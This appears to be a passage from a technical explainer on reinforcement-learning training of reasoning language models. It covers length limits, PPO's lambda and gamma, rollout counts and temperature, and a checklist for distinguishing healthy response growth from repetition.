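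There is better evidence that some of the extra text was unnecessary. Before the second stage, the team fine-tuned a model on correct solutions that had been shortened by removing redundant parts, including repeated checks. This model scored 4 points higher on AIME 2025 than the first-stage model. The gain may come from training only on correct responses, but the new model evidently did not need the deleted checks.

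Responses can get shorter during training even when the length limit leaves them room to grow. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens and no explicit length penalty, the average response shrank from roughly 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000. After 4,380 steps, average accuracy on nine benchmarks had risen from 37.7% to 54.9%. Unlike the base models in zero RL, this model started with long responses, so training may have had more unnecessary text to remove.

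#### When a limit is too tight

A strict length limit saves tokens but can hurt performance on hard problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to control length in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The method it proposes multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as a response gets longer relative to the group's average. A wrong answer has a reward of zero, so shortening it doesn't raise the reward. The table shows results after 800 steps.

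| Training method | AIME 2024 | Average tokens | MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Reward scaled by relative length | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

On MATH-500, the 4,000-token limit removed three quarters of the text and lowered the score by less than one percentage point, but on AIME it lowered the score by 8.5 points. The useful share of a long response therefore depends on the problem.

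A tight length limit can also discourage useful reflection. Suppose retrying raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, but some responses with a retry reach the limit and score zero. If more than 40% of the responses with a retry reach the limit, the success rate with retrying falls below 30%, and training discourages retrying.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have faced this problem, since its 4,000-token context window is half the response length Zeng and colleagues normally allowed. Its average accuracy still rose from 37.2% to 59.5%, the largest gain of the ten models, while its stopped length barely changed, so longer responses were not necessary for a large improvement.

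Liu and colleagues' benchmark results show how much trained models depend on long responses. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion-parameter zero-RL model averaged 45.9% with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 43.0% with a limit of 3,000, so most of its correct answers did not require a very long chain of thought. With the same reduction, a Qwen model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 fell from 54.7% to 28.5%.

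Some teams raise the length limit gradually. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained Qwen3 base models with a token-level loss and raised the limit from 2,048 to 24,576 tokens during training. They report that this prevented excessive growth in length and sped up training.

### PPO's λ and γ

PPO calculates a separate advantage for each token $t$ from the critic's predictions $V$:

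$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero for every token except the last. If $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus $V(s_t)$.

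Lowering $\lambda$ makes the estimate rely more on the critic and less on the actual outcome. At the common value of 0.95, with $\gamma = 1$, the final reward keeps only 7.7% of its weight at 50 tokens before the end and 0.6% at 100 tokens. *VAPO* (2025) notes that the signal is close to zero over most of a long response. If the model starts a retry 500 tokens before its answer, the retry gets credit only if the critic has learned that retrying improves the chance of success.

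Hu and colleagues compared $\lambda = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.95$. With $\lambda = 1$, the training reward rose quickly to about 0.8 and response length stayed stable. With 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and length became unstable. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes a more severe failure at 0.95, in which responses shortened sharply and accuracy fell as soon as training began. The critic there started from a reward model, which introduced errors of its own, so $\lambda$ was not the only possible cause.

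Fatemi and colleagues object that $\lambda = 1$ adds noise in proportion to response length and can favour short responses whether or not they are correct. Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses still grew longer. Its large batches probably averaged out much of the noise.

Lowering $\gamma$ affects length more directly, because it reduces the value of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer is worth 0.61 at the start of a 500-token response but only 0.14 at the start of a 2,000-token one. To be worthwhile, a retry that lengthens the response from 500 to 2,000 tokens would have to make success about 4.5 times as likely. Hu and colleagues report that values below 1 shortened responses and made it hard to improve final performance, but they do not give the values they tried.

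### Rollouts and temperature

Zeng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem from 1 to 32 while training Mistral-Small-24B. After 100 steps, accuracy was about 6 points higher with 32 rollouts than with 8, and response length was more stable. With 1 or 4 rollouts, training became unstable, and responses grew rapidly without a matching gain in accuracy.

Smaller groups are less likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the chance of such a mixed group is 19% with 4 rollouts and 81% with 32. GRPO's formula gives a single rollout no useful advantage because there are no others to compare it with, so the run with one rollout is not a test of ordinary GRPO.

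Using 32 rollouts also generates four times as many responses per step as using 8. In *Ring-Zero*'s test of 8, 16 and 32 rollouts, the model learned fastest per step with 32, but fastest per hour of training with 8.

A low temperature can remove most of the rare retries that RL needs to reinforce. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model picks the most likely next token 90 times for every time it picks "wait". At 0.6, the ratio is about 1,800 to 1, and at 1.2 it is about 43 to 1.

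In Zeng and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, training at a sampling temperature of 1.0 or 1.2 generally gave better accuracy than training at 0.6 or 0.8. Hu and colleagues tried several temperatures on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found no reason to change from 1.0. Neither team counted instances of reflection in these tests or in those that varied the number of rollouts.

The temperature used in testing can distort measurements of response length. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained at higher temperatures often repeated themselves when tested at temperature 0, where the most likely token is always chosen.

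### Telling healthy growth from repetition

Truncation rate, stopped length and reflection counts can each mislead on their own, but together they rule out most false explanations for growth. A basic check has five steps:

1. Sample responses from the base model and several checkpoints, using the same problems, prompt, temperature and length limit throughout.
2. Plot the truncation rate. If it is high or rising, read some of the truncated responses and generate new ones with twice the limit. Unfinished reasoning will often reach an answer, while a repeating response will usually run to the new limit.
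3. Plot the stopped length separately for correct and wrong responses to the same problems. If only the wrong ones grow, suspect length bias.
4. Count verification and backtracking per response and per 1,000 tokens, using a judge that agrees with human labels at both the start and the end of training.
5. Compare these trends with accuracy. If reflection increases but accuracy does not, the extra checks may be useless.

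The table gives the most likely explanation for four common patterns, with an example of each from SimpleRL-Zoo.

| Truncation rate | Stopped length | Reflection per response | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rising | Rising | Growth that includes more reflection | Mistral-Small-24B |
| Low | Rising | Flat | Longer solutions or padding | Qwen2.5-7B |
| High | Erratic | Low | Repetition or incoherent text | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
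| High | Flat | Any | A limit that is too tight | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
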